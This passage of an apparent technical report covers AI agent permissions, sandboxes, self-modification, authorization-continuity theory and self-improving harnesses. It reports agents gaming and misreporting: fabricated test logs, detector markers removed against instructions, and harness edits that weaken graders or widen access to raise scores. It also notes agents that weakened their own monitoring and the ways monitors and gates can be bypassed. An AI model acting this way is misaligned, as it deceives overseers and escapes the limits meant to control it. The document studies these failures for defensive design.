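| Direct execution, no checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate with text rules | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with a check of the exact file before it runs | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with a sandbox (the deployed version) | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The last two variants differ only in the sandbox, so the sandbox caused the fall from 30.8% to 7.7%. It stopped 27 of the 36 commands that had got past everything else. The gate had missed them because of how they were written, but the sandbox could stop them because it acts on the file a command tries to change. Jing therefore warns against crediting the whole improvement to the separation of roles.

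The deployed version did less well on openly dangerous operations, wrongly allowing 23.0% of them. The comparable figure for models with only a prompt is 78.1%, and a request for approval counts as permission in both figures. The comparison is rough because the models were tested on a sample of the cases and the deployed version on all of them.

The 11.1% false-denial rate comes from 6 of 54 ordinary tasks, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 22%. The gate had approved all six, but they failed because its rules allowed work in the computer's temporary folder while the sandbox allowed changes only in the project folder. Giving the gate and the sandbox the same boundary might prevent most of these false denials, though Jing did not test that.

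Checking an action before it runs can also help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a benchmark that scores the final state of the data an agent has worked on. The paper found that blocking forbidden actions raised the success rate on this benchmark, because some of them would have silently corrupted the data beyond recovery.

### One approval, one action

Jing's design has two rules for approvals. The first is that an approval applies only to the exact content that will run. Suppose a user reads and approves an agent's script to delete three old branches. If the approval covered only the stated purpose, "delete three old branches", the agent could change the script afterwards and still run it. Even if the change were an honest attempt to fix an error, nobody would have approved the new version.

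To prevent this, the gate computes a digest of the approved file, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. The executor computes the digest again just before running the file and refuses to run it if the two don't match. This second check raised the share of misused approvals the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. It had no effect on disguised commands, since nobody had altered those after approval.

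An early version of the system lacked this protection and compared only the stated intentions. In a live test with seven altered scripts, two deleted a decoy file that Jing had set out. After the correction, none of the seven ran.

The second rule is that each approval works only once. Suppose a user approves a script that empties a test database, and after it runs, a colleague fills the database with new data. The script hasn't changed, so its digest still matches, but running it again would destroy the colleague's work. The executor marks the approval as used when it runs the script, and a second run needs a new approval. An earlier version that accepted old approvals blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse one, while the version with single-use approvals blocked all of them.

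Single-use approvals are much stricter than Claude Code's "don't ask again" option, but they require the user to answer more requests. They therefore make most sense for actions that are hard to reverse.

### How far the results reach

Jing designed the system, wrote the benchmark and ran the tests alone, on a single Windows computer. Jing finalized the test cases before evaluating any version and published the raw results. But the tests cover only the disguised commands that Jing thought of, and a determined attacker might think of others.

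The 7.7% also comes partly from a software model of the sandbox rather than the real one. Jing later ran 94 harmful commands against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) took effect. The software model had not predicted that any of these five would succeed, so the similarity between the two rates is weaker support for the 7.7% than it appears. A separate comparison of 88 commands gives stronger evidence that the real sandbox makes a difference, because 45 more commands ran with it off than with it on.

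The study excluded agents that cooperate to get around the rules. This is a serious gap for separation of duties, which requires an independent approver. If two agents work towards the same goal and one approves the other's proposals, those proposals get no independent check. Jing also didn't test what happens when an agent asks a person for access beyond the sandbox and the person agrees.

An auditor can review only what the log contains. When two processes wrote to Jing's log at once, it lost 9.66% of the records, and with eight it lost 31.32%. A lock that made the processes take turns eliminated the loss, but each write took about four and a half times as long.

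### Harm inside the boundary

Even a perfectly enforced limit allows any action within it. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested a checker outside the model that let an agent delete files only within a set area. In 1,350 trials, the agent deleted no files outside that area, despite 83 attempts to do so. More than half of the trials ended before any model ran because the checker rejected forged or altered records. Leong therefore treats the result as a test that the checks work as designed, not an estimate of how well they would withstand a skilled attacker.

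The checker did not prevent unwanted deletions inside the permitted area, which occurred in 31 of 42 trials where the request came with valid authority. Like a permission rule, it could not tell whether the user wanted a deletion. Similarly, in Jing's tests with the real sandbox, three of the five commands that took effect deleted files inside the project folder, where the agent was supposed to work.

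A tighter boundary can prevent more of this harm, but it may also stop the agent from completing its task. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted attacks in two coding tasks and ran them in several harnesses with network access on and off. Cutting off the network reduced the attacks' success rate from 57.1% to 0.8%. The share of task requirements that the agents met also fell by 24.5 percentage points, almost entirely on steps that needed the network. The test covered only two tasks and one model, GLM-5.2, so it can't establish how large the drop would typically be. But it does show that an agent may need the same connection to install a legitimate package that an attack needs to send data out.

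A list of allowed sites is a compromise between these two settings, but a site on the list can still receive data it shouldn't. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let private data leave the computer. By default, its relay checks the destination's name but doesn't inspect the contents of encrypted traffic.

### Mistakes in setting the boundary

The operating system enforces the boundary it is given, including any mistakes in it. One common mistake is leaving a protection off. Zhu, Huang and colleagues examined 40 coding harnesses for ten security features and confirmed 205 instances, of which 109 were off by default. Excluding automatic approval, which is safer off, 83 of 175 instances were off by default, or just under half.

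If a user turns on the sandbox but a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. A separate setting prevents Claude Code from starting in that case, and Anthropic suggests it for organisations that require sandboxing.

A permission rule can let a command run outside a sandbox, which users may not expect. When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may retry it outside. A rule that allows the command also approves the retry, so a user who wrote the rule to avoid routine prompts may have allowed the command to run with full access. Administrators can turn off these retries and can stop a project's own files from loosening the sandbox.

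Specialists make such mistakes too. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported failures of network isolation in their own security tests. Reviewing a design on paper may not reveal these mistakes. Jing found four defects in the separation-of-duties system, all by running it. One made the system refuse certain legitimate requests every time, which looked like strictness in the overall results. Anthropic recommends a similar live test for Claude Code's sandbox, in which the user asks the agent to run a few commands that the sandbox should block. The agent has to run them because commands the user types usually run outside the sandbox.

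## What an agent may change about itself

Many agents can change parts of themselves, which may include their own limits. A change counts as self-modification only if it lasts and alters what governs the agent's later behaviour. Editing a user's spreadsheet doesn't count, however long the edit lasts, and neither does making a plan that the agent drops at the end of a task.

### The forms of self-modification

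The table lists the forms roughly by reach, starting with those that the model may ignore.

| What changes | A change today | Its effect tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The agent notes that the user prefers short answers | The note appears in later prompts, and the model usually takes it into account |
| Standing instructions | It adds "run the tests before finishing" to its instructions | The model reads this as a rule for every task |
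| Skills | It saves a procedure and a script for releasing software | It repeats the procedure, mistakes included, whenever a similar task comes up |
| Settings | It adds a command to the list that needs no approval | The harness runs that command without asking |
| Tools and packages | It connects to a new outside service | It can take actions that were impossible before |
| Harness code | It rewrites the code that carries out tool calls | Every later call passes through the new code, which may lack an old check |
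| Model weights | It trains its model on records of its own work | The model may respond differently to any prompt |

Memory and standing instructions affect an agent only through its prompt, so the harness can still block any action they lead the model to attempt. Settings, tools and harness code take effect regardless of what the model does with them. A skill can work in both ways because it may contain text and code. This order of risk is only approximate, since a false note about which database is safe to empty could do more harm than a new package. Research systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite their own code.

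A behaviour can also move from an agent's harness into its model's weights. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of Harness-Zero, a research system in which a specialised harness first gets a model to behave in a certain way. Training then builds that behaviour into the weights, and the model runs without the specialised harness. If the old harness contained a check, the model may now only imitate it. Shajari argues that this imitation can't replace an enforced control where a policy requires one.

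### When a note becomes a rule

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users write standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, and the agent writes separate notes on what it has discovered, such as the command that builds the project. The instructions and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes load at the start of every conversation. Anthropic says the model treats both as context rather than enforced configuration, so a note can influence the model in much the same way as an instruction.

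Suppose an agent finds that the login tests fail when the test database is full. It writes in its memory: "If the login tests fail, empty the database and run them again." The note accurately records what worked that day. A month later, the whole team is using the same database. The tests fail for another reason, and the agent follows the note and empties the database. It has treated its own note as permission to do this, although nobody gave it that permission.

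*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) offers a test for such cases. A change matters if it can influence a protected action, meaning one the limits are there to control, under a permission the agent already holds. By this test, the database note changes the agent's controls and the note about short answers does not, even though both are in the same file. Text the agent reads for a single answer may not matter at first, but it can once the agent saves it. The paper cites research in which attackers turned experiences that were correct in one context into harmful general rules, and other work in which even harmless experience made agents less safe in high-risk settings.

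The test is hard to automate because somebody has to judge what a sentence might lead a model to do. Products mostly set limits by file instead.

### How products restrict self-modification

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists the paths that Claude Code protects. They include the folder that holds the agent's settings, a file that connects it to outside tools, and the start-up files whose commands run whenever a terminal opens. In manual mode, the harness prompts the user for approval before the agent writes to any of these paths. In auto mode, it sends the write to the automated reviewer, and in the mode that runs only pre-approved actions, it blocks the write. The write goes through unchecked only in the mode that skips permission checks, and during planning in sessions where that mode is available.

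No allow rule bypasses this check, but the user can turn it off. When the harness prompts the user about an edit to that folder, one option lets Claude edit its own settings for the rest of the session. A user who picks it to save time on one edit also turns off the check for later ones.

Claude Code also limits what a project's settings file can do. If the file selects the mode that skips checks, a terminal session starts in manual mode instead. If the file selects auto mode, the harness ignores that too, but it then uses the product's built-in starting mode rather than the one in the user's own settings. On several plans the built-in mode is auto mode, so an agent that edited the file could still move the next session into auto mode against the user's choice. The user can't switch modes by asking Claude in the chat, so an agent can't switch modes by misreading a message.

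In auto mode, the reviewer has a standing rule against an agent changing its own permission settings. Anthropic classes this, along with disabling logs, as an action that makes a system harder to monitor or defend. Later versions also block an agent from operating Claude Code's interface as if it were the user, and from writing to its session transcripts, which contain entries that Claude Code uses for its checks. But the reviewer is a model that receives these rules as instructions, and it can misapply them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, for example because the user had approved something similar earlier.

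Coding assistants that could write to their own configuration have bypassed approval entirely. Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* describes a GitHub Copilot flaw, disclosed in August 2025, that let planted text change a settings file without the user's approval and run commands.

NanoClaw runs AI agents in containers. According to its *Agent self-modification*, an agent may freely edit its memory, standing instructions and working files. It can request a new package or tool server (a program that supplies further tools), but an administrator has to approve the request. It can read its source code and container settings but can't change them, because the host computer makes those files read-only inside the container.

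A request names the packages, or the command that starts the tool server, and can include the agent's reason. The host checks the package names against strict patterns because they become part of a command. If the administrator approves, the host makes the change and restarts the container, so the agent never edits its own configuration. If there is no administrator to ask, the request fails.

An agent can install a package for one session without approval, because later sessions won't have it. It needs approval to add a package to every future session.

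NanoClaw's stated reason for requiring approval is that an agent under prompt injection would ask for this kind of new capability. But an injection could also lead the agent to write a harmful standing instruction, which needs no approval and so leaves no approval trail. The folder that holds these instructions is not under version control either. Somebody has to read the files to find a bad instruction, then edit the text or restore a backup to undo it.

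### Does yesterday's permission still hold?

Protecting a settings file controls who may change it, but doesn't determine whether an agent should keep its permissions after a change, even an approved one. For example, a user might let a coding agent diagnose a failing test. Later in the session, the agent might save tool output as a general rule, replace a local test program with one that uses the network, or hand the release to a sub-agent. The user evaluated only the earlier agent, but the changed one may have the same access to the project, the network and stored passwords.

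Zhang and Zhang call this the problem of "authorization continuity" and argue that the usual ways of handling it respond to too few changes or too many. Full access granted for a session stays in force however the agent changes. Asking the user before each action never relies on an old permission, but it produces the most prompts. A system could instead cancel the permission whenever any byte of the agent's state changes, but that would also cancel it after many harmless updates. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, add that this rule would reject even a new version that gave up some of its access. Checking only whether the list of tools has changed is less disruptive, but it misses new memories and instructions, as well as a change in the service behind a tool whose name stays the same.

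Zhang and Zhang's model, published in July 2026, separates two decisions that these rules combine: whether a permission survives a change, and how much the agent may do if it does. A grant fixes three things when the user issues it. The effect ceiling *B* is the set of all effects the grant can ever allow. An effect is a type of action together with what it touches, such as updating files in one folder. The initial active authority is the part of *B* the agent may use at the start. The transition envelope lists the kinds of change the grant survives.

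A monitor outside the agent applies both limits. As the work proceeds, the software running the agent can propose a new active authority, *Q*. The monitor then sets the active authority *P* by the rule

*P* = *Q* ∩ *B*

so that anything proposed outside the ceiling drops out. A proposal that only gives up authority needs no justification. Any other proposal must meet an evidence condition written into the grant, and this includes a swap of one effect for another. Only a new grant from the user can replace *B*.

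The envelope applies separately. If the monitor has detected any change that is not on the list, it suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if everything the agent could do still lies within *B*. For example, switching to another company's model might not change the possible effects, but the user never agreed to let that model produce them.

Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of change that a monitor should look for. They overlap, and the right response depends on the grant.

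| Kind of change | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | A new model, instruction, skill or memory | Re-evaluate the agent, and continue only if the envelope covers the change |
| Capability | A new tool, password or network connection | Recalculate the active authority |
| Delegation | A new sub-agent | Give it only the part of its parent's authority that its subtask needs |
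| Task phase | Moving from testing to deployment | Require an explicit approval step |
| Trust context | Text from a web page becomes a lasting note | Track where the text came from, and review before high-impact actions |
| Enforcement | A weaker sandbox or approval policy | Stop, and accept such changes only from outside the agent |

A change of task phase leaves the agent the same, so it is not self-modification. It is on the list because the next action may have much more serious consequences than the user had in mind when granting permission.

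### From fixing tests to deployment

Zhang and Zhang illustrate the model with an agent that saves a memory, gains a network tool and then moves on to deployment. The sets below are one way to fill in that example. Let *report* mean sending test results to the company's results server, and let the user fix:

- the ceiling *B* = {read, edit, test, report}
- the initial active authority *P* = {read, edit, test}
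- an envelope that covers new memories and new tools, but not the move to deployment

| Event | Proposed *Q* | *Q* ∩ *B* | Does the grant survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent saves a note about the tests | {read, edit, test} | {read, edit, test} | Yes |
| A networked test program replaces the local one | {read, edit, test, report} | {read, edit, test, report} | Yes |
| The work moves to deployment | {read, edit, test, report, deploy} | {read, edit, test, report} | No |

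The note changes neither the proposal nor the active authority. The new test program makes *report* necessary, because the agent can no longer run the tests without sending the results. The user has already placed *report* within the ceiling, but adding it to the active authority is an expansion, so the evidence condition applies. If the grant requires a colleague's approval and the colleague refuses, *P* stays at {read, edit, test} and the agent can't use the new program.

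At deployment, the intersection removes *deploy*, which was never in *B*. The envelope also doesn't cover the new phase, so the monitor suspends the whole grant, and the agent can't take any protected action until the user decides what to do next. The model, harness and list of tools haven't changed, so a system that only compared tools would not detect the new phase.

The two limits can give different results. If the envelope had covered deployment, the grant would have survived, but the agent still could not have deployed anything. If the envelope had not covered new tools, the grant would have ended when the networked program arrived, even though *report* was within the ceiling.

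### The non-amplification theorem

Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent can't gain effects beyond the user's ceilings by changing itself. The theorem has four conditions:

1. Every protected effect has to pass through the monitor.
2. The effects an action really has are among those that the monitor has verified it requests.
3. All active authority, including any that the agent passes to sub-agents, lies within a ceiling that the user issued.
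4. The agent can't control the monitor.

Under these conditions, every protected effect belongs to at least one ceiling that the user issued.

The proof is short. Write Req(*a*) for the effects that an action *a* requests and Eff(*a*) for the effects it really has. For every action that the monitor lets through,

Eff(*a*) ⊆ Req(*a*) ⊆ *P* ⊆ *B*

The first inclusion is condition 2. The monitor checks the second before letting the action run. The third holds because *P* is an intersection with *B*. Condition 1 rules out any other way to produce a protected effect, so the chain covers all of them. The chain does not depend on the agent's history, so the number of changes makes no difference.

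A longer version in the paper's appendix covers sub-agents. Each sub-agent's authority must lie within its parent's, and the chain of parents is finite, so it always leads up to a ceiling that the user issued.

The guarantee is only as strong as *B*. If a user grants full access to everything, the theorem still holds but rules nothing out.

### How the conditions can fail

Condition 1 fails when a product checks one way of causing an effect but not another. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, can ask for approval before an AI agent edits a sensitive file. But Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that this isn't guaranteed to prevent changes made through commands and other tools, and that modes that approve actions automatically can bypass it.

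Condition 2 is probably the hardest to meet. Zhang and Zhang show how it can fail even when the monitor follows its rules perfectly. Suppose a user's ceiling allows tests but no network traffic. The harness loads a new network tool without notifying the monitor, which still treats the agent as having none. The agent then asks to run the tests, and the monitor allows it because the request is for *test* alone. The test program now sends its output to an outside server, so the real effects are *test* and a network transmission. This repeats on every run, so the number of effects outside the ceiling can grow without limit, even if the other conditions are strengthened.

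A monitor therefore has to detect every relevant change and determine what each one makes possible. Some changes are hard to detect, such as a provider's unannounced model update. Others are risky only in combination. For example, an envelope might allow the agent to add a package and edit a configuration file, which together could open a network connection. Zhang and Zhang regard this as the main open problem in their model. No monitor can calculate exactly what a series of permitted actions might achieve, because those actions include running arbitrary programs. Monitors have to overestimate, which is safe but blocks some legitimate work.

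Condition 3 fails if a sub-agent inherits all of its parent's permissions, including ones the user never considered giving it. The longer proof also requires that each action fall under a single grant. If an agent could combine two narrow grants to justify one action, it might do something that neither was meant to allow.

Protected settings matter so much for this result because of condition 4. An agent that can loosen its approval policy or switch off logging directly violates the condition, and agents have weakened their own monitoring in real incidents. NanoClaw's read-only files fit the condition fairly well, but Claude Code's auto mode fits it less well because the reviewer may approve a change to the settings. Anthropic offers a restricted type of session in which the reviewer can't approve such changes.

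Even when all four conditions hold, the theorem covers only individual effects. An agent might read a secret under one permission and send a message under another. Both effects are within the ceiling, but together they could leak the secret. The theorem also does not establish that an action serves the user's purpose, since an agent with permission to edit source files can still make a bad edit.

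### Why a good record can't raise the ceiling

Companies often give an agent more freedom as its record improves. In Zhang and Zhang's model, a good record can be a reason to activate more of *B*, but it can never make *B* larger.

One reason is that the agent often produces the evidence itself. Passing tests may show that it writes good code, but an agent that can edit the tests can also make them pass by changing them. An attacker who can steer the agent may be able to produce whatever record satisfies the evidence condition. Against such an attacker, the real limit is *B*, however small the active authority currently is.

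A low error rate suggests that an agent handles ordinary work well, but it doesn't show that the agent would resist planted instructions. It also shows little about how the agent will behave with a tool it has never used.

Weak evidence is tolerable with a fixed ceiling because, even if the evidence is worthless or forged, *P* can grow no larger than *B*, which the user accepted at the start. Zhang and Zhang contrast this with schemes that promote an agent through stages of autonomy and remove the last limit at the highest stage. If the agent can earn each promotion through its own conduct, such a scheme guarantees only the highest stage's limit, even while the agent is at the lowest stage.

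A company can keep some authority out of an attacker's reach even below *B*, but only by requiring evidence that the agent can't create, such as an independent evaluation, a person's signature, or a waiting period. Zhang and Zhang advise making every path to the most dangerous permissions depend on such evidence. A user who is impressed by an agent's record can also decide to issue a new grant with a higher ceiling.

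Active authority also tends to increase during a session, because evidence accumulates and nothing forces the agent to give authority back. Zhang and Zhang suggest that unused authority should lapse after a set number of steps. This reduces the damage from ordinary mistakes but doesn't strengthen the guarantee against an attacker, since the agent can earn the authority back the same way.

### Copies and outdated evaluations

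A ceiling on each agent doesn't limit the total across several agents. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that may spend up to 100 units and produces two modified copies of itself. Both modifications are harmless and within the envelope, so a rule that judges each copy separately gives each one the original grant, and together the copies can spend 200 units.

Zhang and Zhang had left this problem open. Zhu and Wang's October 2026 solution is a central ledger that divides the original agent's remaining budget among its copies and deactivates the original at the same time. The ledger treats a restored older version as a new agent, even if its code is identical to the original's, so restoring a backup doesn't bring back money the agent has already spent. If the user revokes the original's authority, the copies lose theirs too.

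A change can also make an old safety evaluation irrelevant. Shajari distinguishes between evidence that is valid and evidence that applies. Suppose a company evaluates an agent with version 17 of its harness, and the agent then changes the harness, creating version 18. The evaluation is still genuine and in date, but if it depended on something the change affected, it may reveal little about the agent now running.

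Shajari describes three responses, which a company can combine. It can confine the agent to a sandbox, or to making recommendations, until there is new evidence. It can let the agent keep only the permissions whose supporting evidence still applies. Or it can let the agent keep all its permissions, if the original evaluation explicitly covered this kind of change. As in Zhang and Zhang's model, an agent never raises the ceiling on its permissions by learning something new. Someone with the authority to raise it must decide to do so separately.

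Changes to an agent's authority also need to cover actions it has already submitted. In Shajari's design, the system assigns a new number each time an agent's authority changes and attaches the current number to every approval. If a trading agent's order is waiting in a queue under number 41 when the agent's limits shrink, the number changes to 42 and the system rejects the order. The agent can ask again under the new limits.

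None of this work includes data from deployed agents. Zhang and Zhang present their paper as a formalisation and do not measure how often permissions become outdated or the resources needed to run their model. They propose a study that would repeat tasks while changing the agent in controlled ways. It would record how often old grants persist, how often changed agents go beyond their original effects, how often harmless changes suspend a grant, and how often users have to authorise the agent again. Shajari tested a prototype only on simulated trading. Zhu and Wang ran 32 test decisions through two versions of their system and got the intended result all 64 times, which shows that the software follows its design in those cases.

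Someone also has to choose the ceiling, *B*. A high ceiling weakens the guarantee, and a low one interrupts useful work. Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for setting it and leave the choice to product defaults, company policy or task-specific rules.

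## Agents that rewrite their own software

Engineers usually improve a harness by reading the records of failed runs and fixing what went wrong. In some research systems, the agent itself or a separate model studies past runs and rewrites the harness code, while the weights of the agent's model stay fixed. An edit meant to improve performance can also remove a limit that the harness enforces.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

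The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. In practice, nobody can prove this about a realistic AI system. A new testing tool, for example, may help one model and confuse another. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with an experiment. Their system changes its code, tests the result and keeps a growing archive of versions. It begins with a simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files, and then repeats these steps:

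1. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours versions with high scores and few offspring, but any version has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent tries 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the strongest candidates go on to a total of 200.
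5. The new agent joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code. It doesn't have to beat its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the test tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source Python projects, up from 20% at the start. Among other changes, the system had added a more precise editing tool and a routine that made several attempts at a task and chose the best. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now old, but the improvements carried over to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the original harness solved 19.0% of tasks and the evolved one 59.5%.

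The lenient rule in step 5 helped. Twice in the best agent's lineage, a new version scored worse than its parent, but its descendants outscored every earlier version. A variant of the system that kept only its latest working version made less progress.

Among later systems, Live-SWE-Agent alters its tools while working on a task, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). HyperAgents, another later system, can also edit the procedure that produces its edits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes this as a step towards fully open-ended systems.

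### Diagnose, propose, validate, deploy

Two Google researchers, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, fit many of these systems into one framework. It divides the harness into four editable parts: what the model sees and remembers, when it continues or stops, the tools it acts with, and the checks on its finished work. The improvement loop has four stages:

1. Diagnose failures. The system runs the current harness on a set of development tasks and looks for faults that recur across many runs. If the model found the right fix but the editing tool rejected its format, the harness is at fault. If every tool worked and the model still failed on each retry, the system proposes no edit, because the problem probably lies in the model.
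2. Propose edits. A model writes a code change aimed at a recurring fault.
3. Validate. The system tests the new harness, including on tasks that played no part in the diagnosis, and rejects it if it fails an acceptance gate.
4. Deploy. The system merges the change into the standard harness, stores it in an archive, or uses it only for certain kinds of task.

Without the third stage, the loop tends to learn the quirks of its development tasks, for example by adding code that reacts to particular words in them. Shah and Kathrotia therefore define the goal as a maximum under two constraints:

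maximise E[*R*(*τ*)] over all harnesses *h*

subject to E[*C*(*τ*)] ≤ *B* and *G*(*h*, *h*₀) = 1

Here *τ* is the record of one run. *R* is 1 if the run solved its task and 0 if not, so its average E[*R*] is the share of tasks solved. *C* is the number of tokens the run used (tokens are the pieces of text a model processes), and *B* is the limit on its average. The acceptance gate *G* equals 1 only if the changed code ran during testing and the new harness *h* did no worse than the starting harness *h*₀ on the validation tasks. Requiring the code to run prevents an edit that does nothing from passing by luck.

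Neither constraint limits what the harness may access. A harness could give itself a network connection, solve more tasks as a result, and still satisfy both constraints, so Shah and Kathrotia limit permissions with a separate rule.

### What the gate achieved

Shah and Kathrotia tested the framework on 60 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite. They used 12 for diagnosis and 8 for validation, and held back 40 for the final comparison, half of them from a project that the loop had not been run on. The agent ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash. They then moved each harness unchanged to a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon.

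| Method | Solved on first model (of 40) | Tokens per task, first model | Solved on stronger model (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 2 | 114,800 | 4 |
| Written rules added to the prompt | 1 | 60,500 | 6 |
| Full rewrite, no gate | 17 | 451,600 | 12 |
| One part at a time, with gate | 16 | 46,700 | 15 |

Shah and Kathrotia conclude that gated edits outperform full rewrites. On the first model, the gated harness used fewer tokens but solved one task fewer than the full rewrite. On the stronger model it solved three more tasks out of 40, a difference that could easily be chance. The nearly tenfold difference in token use is much less likely to be chance.

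The experiment can't show how much the gate contributed, because the gated method also edited one part at a time, had a token limit, and used 100 test runs in its search, while the full rewrite used 24. In one case, the gate rejected an edit that raised the agent's limit from 12 turns to 18. The edit sharply increased success on the development tasks, but success on the validation tasks fell and token use went over the limit. The full rewrite had no such check and raised the turn limit to 28, which accounts for much of its token use.

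The first written rule told the agent never to finish with an empty or untested change, yet on the unfamiliar project the share of runs that ended without a proper check rose from 15% to 30%. The gated harness enforced a similar rule in code, and none of its runs on the same model ended without a proper check.

### What must stay out of the agent's reach

The loop keeps edits that raise the score, whether they improve the agent or make the test easier. If the agent can write to the grading script, the loop will therefore favour edits that weaken the grading. Shah and Kathrotia conclude that a self-editing harness must never control its own grader, logs or permission limits. They recommend keeping the grader and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox. The agent shouldn't be able to read the answers either, so the project's history, which may contain the human fix, must be removed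 before testing begins.

The loop uses logs to diagnose failures, and people use them to check the loop. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, reports that the agent sometimes produced a false log of running and passing tests it had never run. The log became part of the agent's prompt and later misled it into treating its changes as tested.

The researchers then asked the system to reduce this kind of fabrication and scored it with a detector that relied on special markers in the agent's output. Many versions did fabricate less, but in some cases the system removed the markers, despite an explicit instruction not to, and the detector reported success. The agent could not modify the code that maintained the archive, and the researchers noticed the removal because the archive let them trace every change.

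Permission limits need the same protection because wider access is often an easy way to get a higher score. Under Shah and Kathrotia's rule, which works much like an effect ceiling, an edited harness may never have broader access to files, the network or other programs than its parent had. When a company tightens its safety rules, old versions in the archive still carry scores from before the change, so the loop may go on choosing a parent that breaks the new rules unless somebody tests it again.

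Gertler and colleagues point out that keeping logs in protected storage doesn't guarantee that every change was logged, or that the logged action is the one that ran. They propose recording each change at the point where it takes effect, and regularly comparing the log with the configuration an independent observer finds.

A protected grader can also reward bad edits if someone has tampered with the tasks. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which a few poisoned training tasks led a self-modifying agent to write permanent rules into its harness. The rules turned off security checks in later tasks that contained nothing harmful.

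### How common harness tampering is

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for such edits in the published records of five systems. They define harness tampering as a change that breaks an obligation about how the system runs, scores, selects or records its versions, or passes them on to later rounds. In their main example, two lines of an otherwise harmless change replace the measured accuracy with a perfect score before the result is saved. Other obligations include staying within authorised access, crediting results to the right version and keeping required records complete.

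An AI model, GPT 5.6 Luna, did the auditing. The table shows how many iterations (rounds of the loop) had at least one finding, and how many findings remained in the code the final best agent inherited.

| System | What it changes | Iterations with a finding | Average findings in final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Designs for new agents | 84.6% | Records insufficient |
| HyperAgents | Its own code and its editing procedure | 73.6% | 5.2 |
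| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | Its research workspace, not its harness | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | The sequence of steps in a task | 18.3% | 0.3 |

The definition of tampering behind these rates refers only to differences in the code. It doesn't require that the agent meant to deceive or benefited, so the rates don't measure how often agents cheated. A bug that accidentally drops failed runs from a results file counts as tampering. This helps reconcile the 63.1% rate for the Darwin Gödel Machine with its developers' statement that they found no malicious behaviour in its agents. Whether the tampering was deliberate matters less for the loop, because a score that is wrong by accident can still lead it to select the wrong version.

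The real runs also have no verified labels, so nobody knows how many findings are correct. Wang and colleagues tested the auditor on edits with known labels. They had another model insert pairs of edits into recorded changes from three of the systems. Each pair contained one edit that tampered and a harmless one that appeared to do the same job. Luna was right 89.6% of the time when it had to judge particular lines. When it had to find the tampering itself, as in the real audit, it found 74.9% of the planted cases and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits.

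A low false-positive rate per edit can still produce false findings in many iterations. If an iteration contained ten harmless edits and Luna had an independent 6.3% chance of flagging each, the chance that it would flag at least one would be about 48% (1 − 0.937¹⁰). The real effect may be smaller, because the planted harmless edits were unusually similar to tampering. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted cases of tampering, so the percentages in the table could be too high or too low. Systems that make larger changes in each iteration also give the auditor more chances to find something.

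Stronger auditors reduce only part of this uncertainty. GPT 5.6 Sol found 86.7% of the planted tampering but also flagged 9.3% of the harmless edits, and its test cost about $244, compared with $8 for Luna. Luna correctly named the violated obligation in only 46.0% of the planted cases, so the study's comparison of the kinds of tampering in each system is less reliable than its overall rates.

The evidence on persistence is probably the most useful for designing limits. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present in the final best agent after 80 to 100 iterations. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive accepted any version that ran and could edit code, so it had no rule for removing tampered versions. An acceptance gate that tests only performance wouldn't remove them either, so each change needs an integrity check before later versions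 build on it.

### When AI writes the code behind its successor

AI companies also use their models to help build the next ones. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing covered in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Running a project is a larger role than writing code, and Anthropic measures it separately. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from almost none in February. Huamani (2026) explains in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that "led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the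 company in August.

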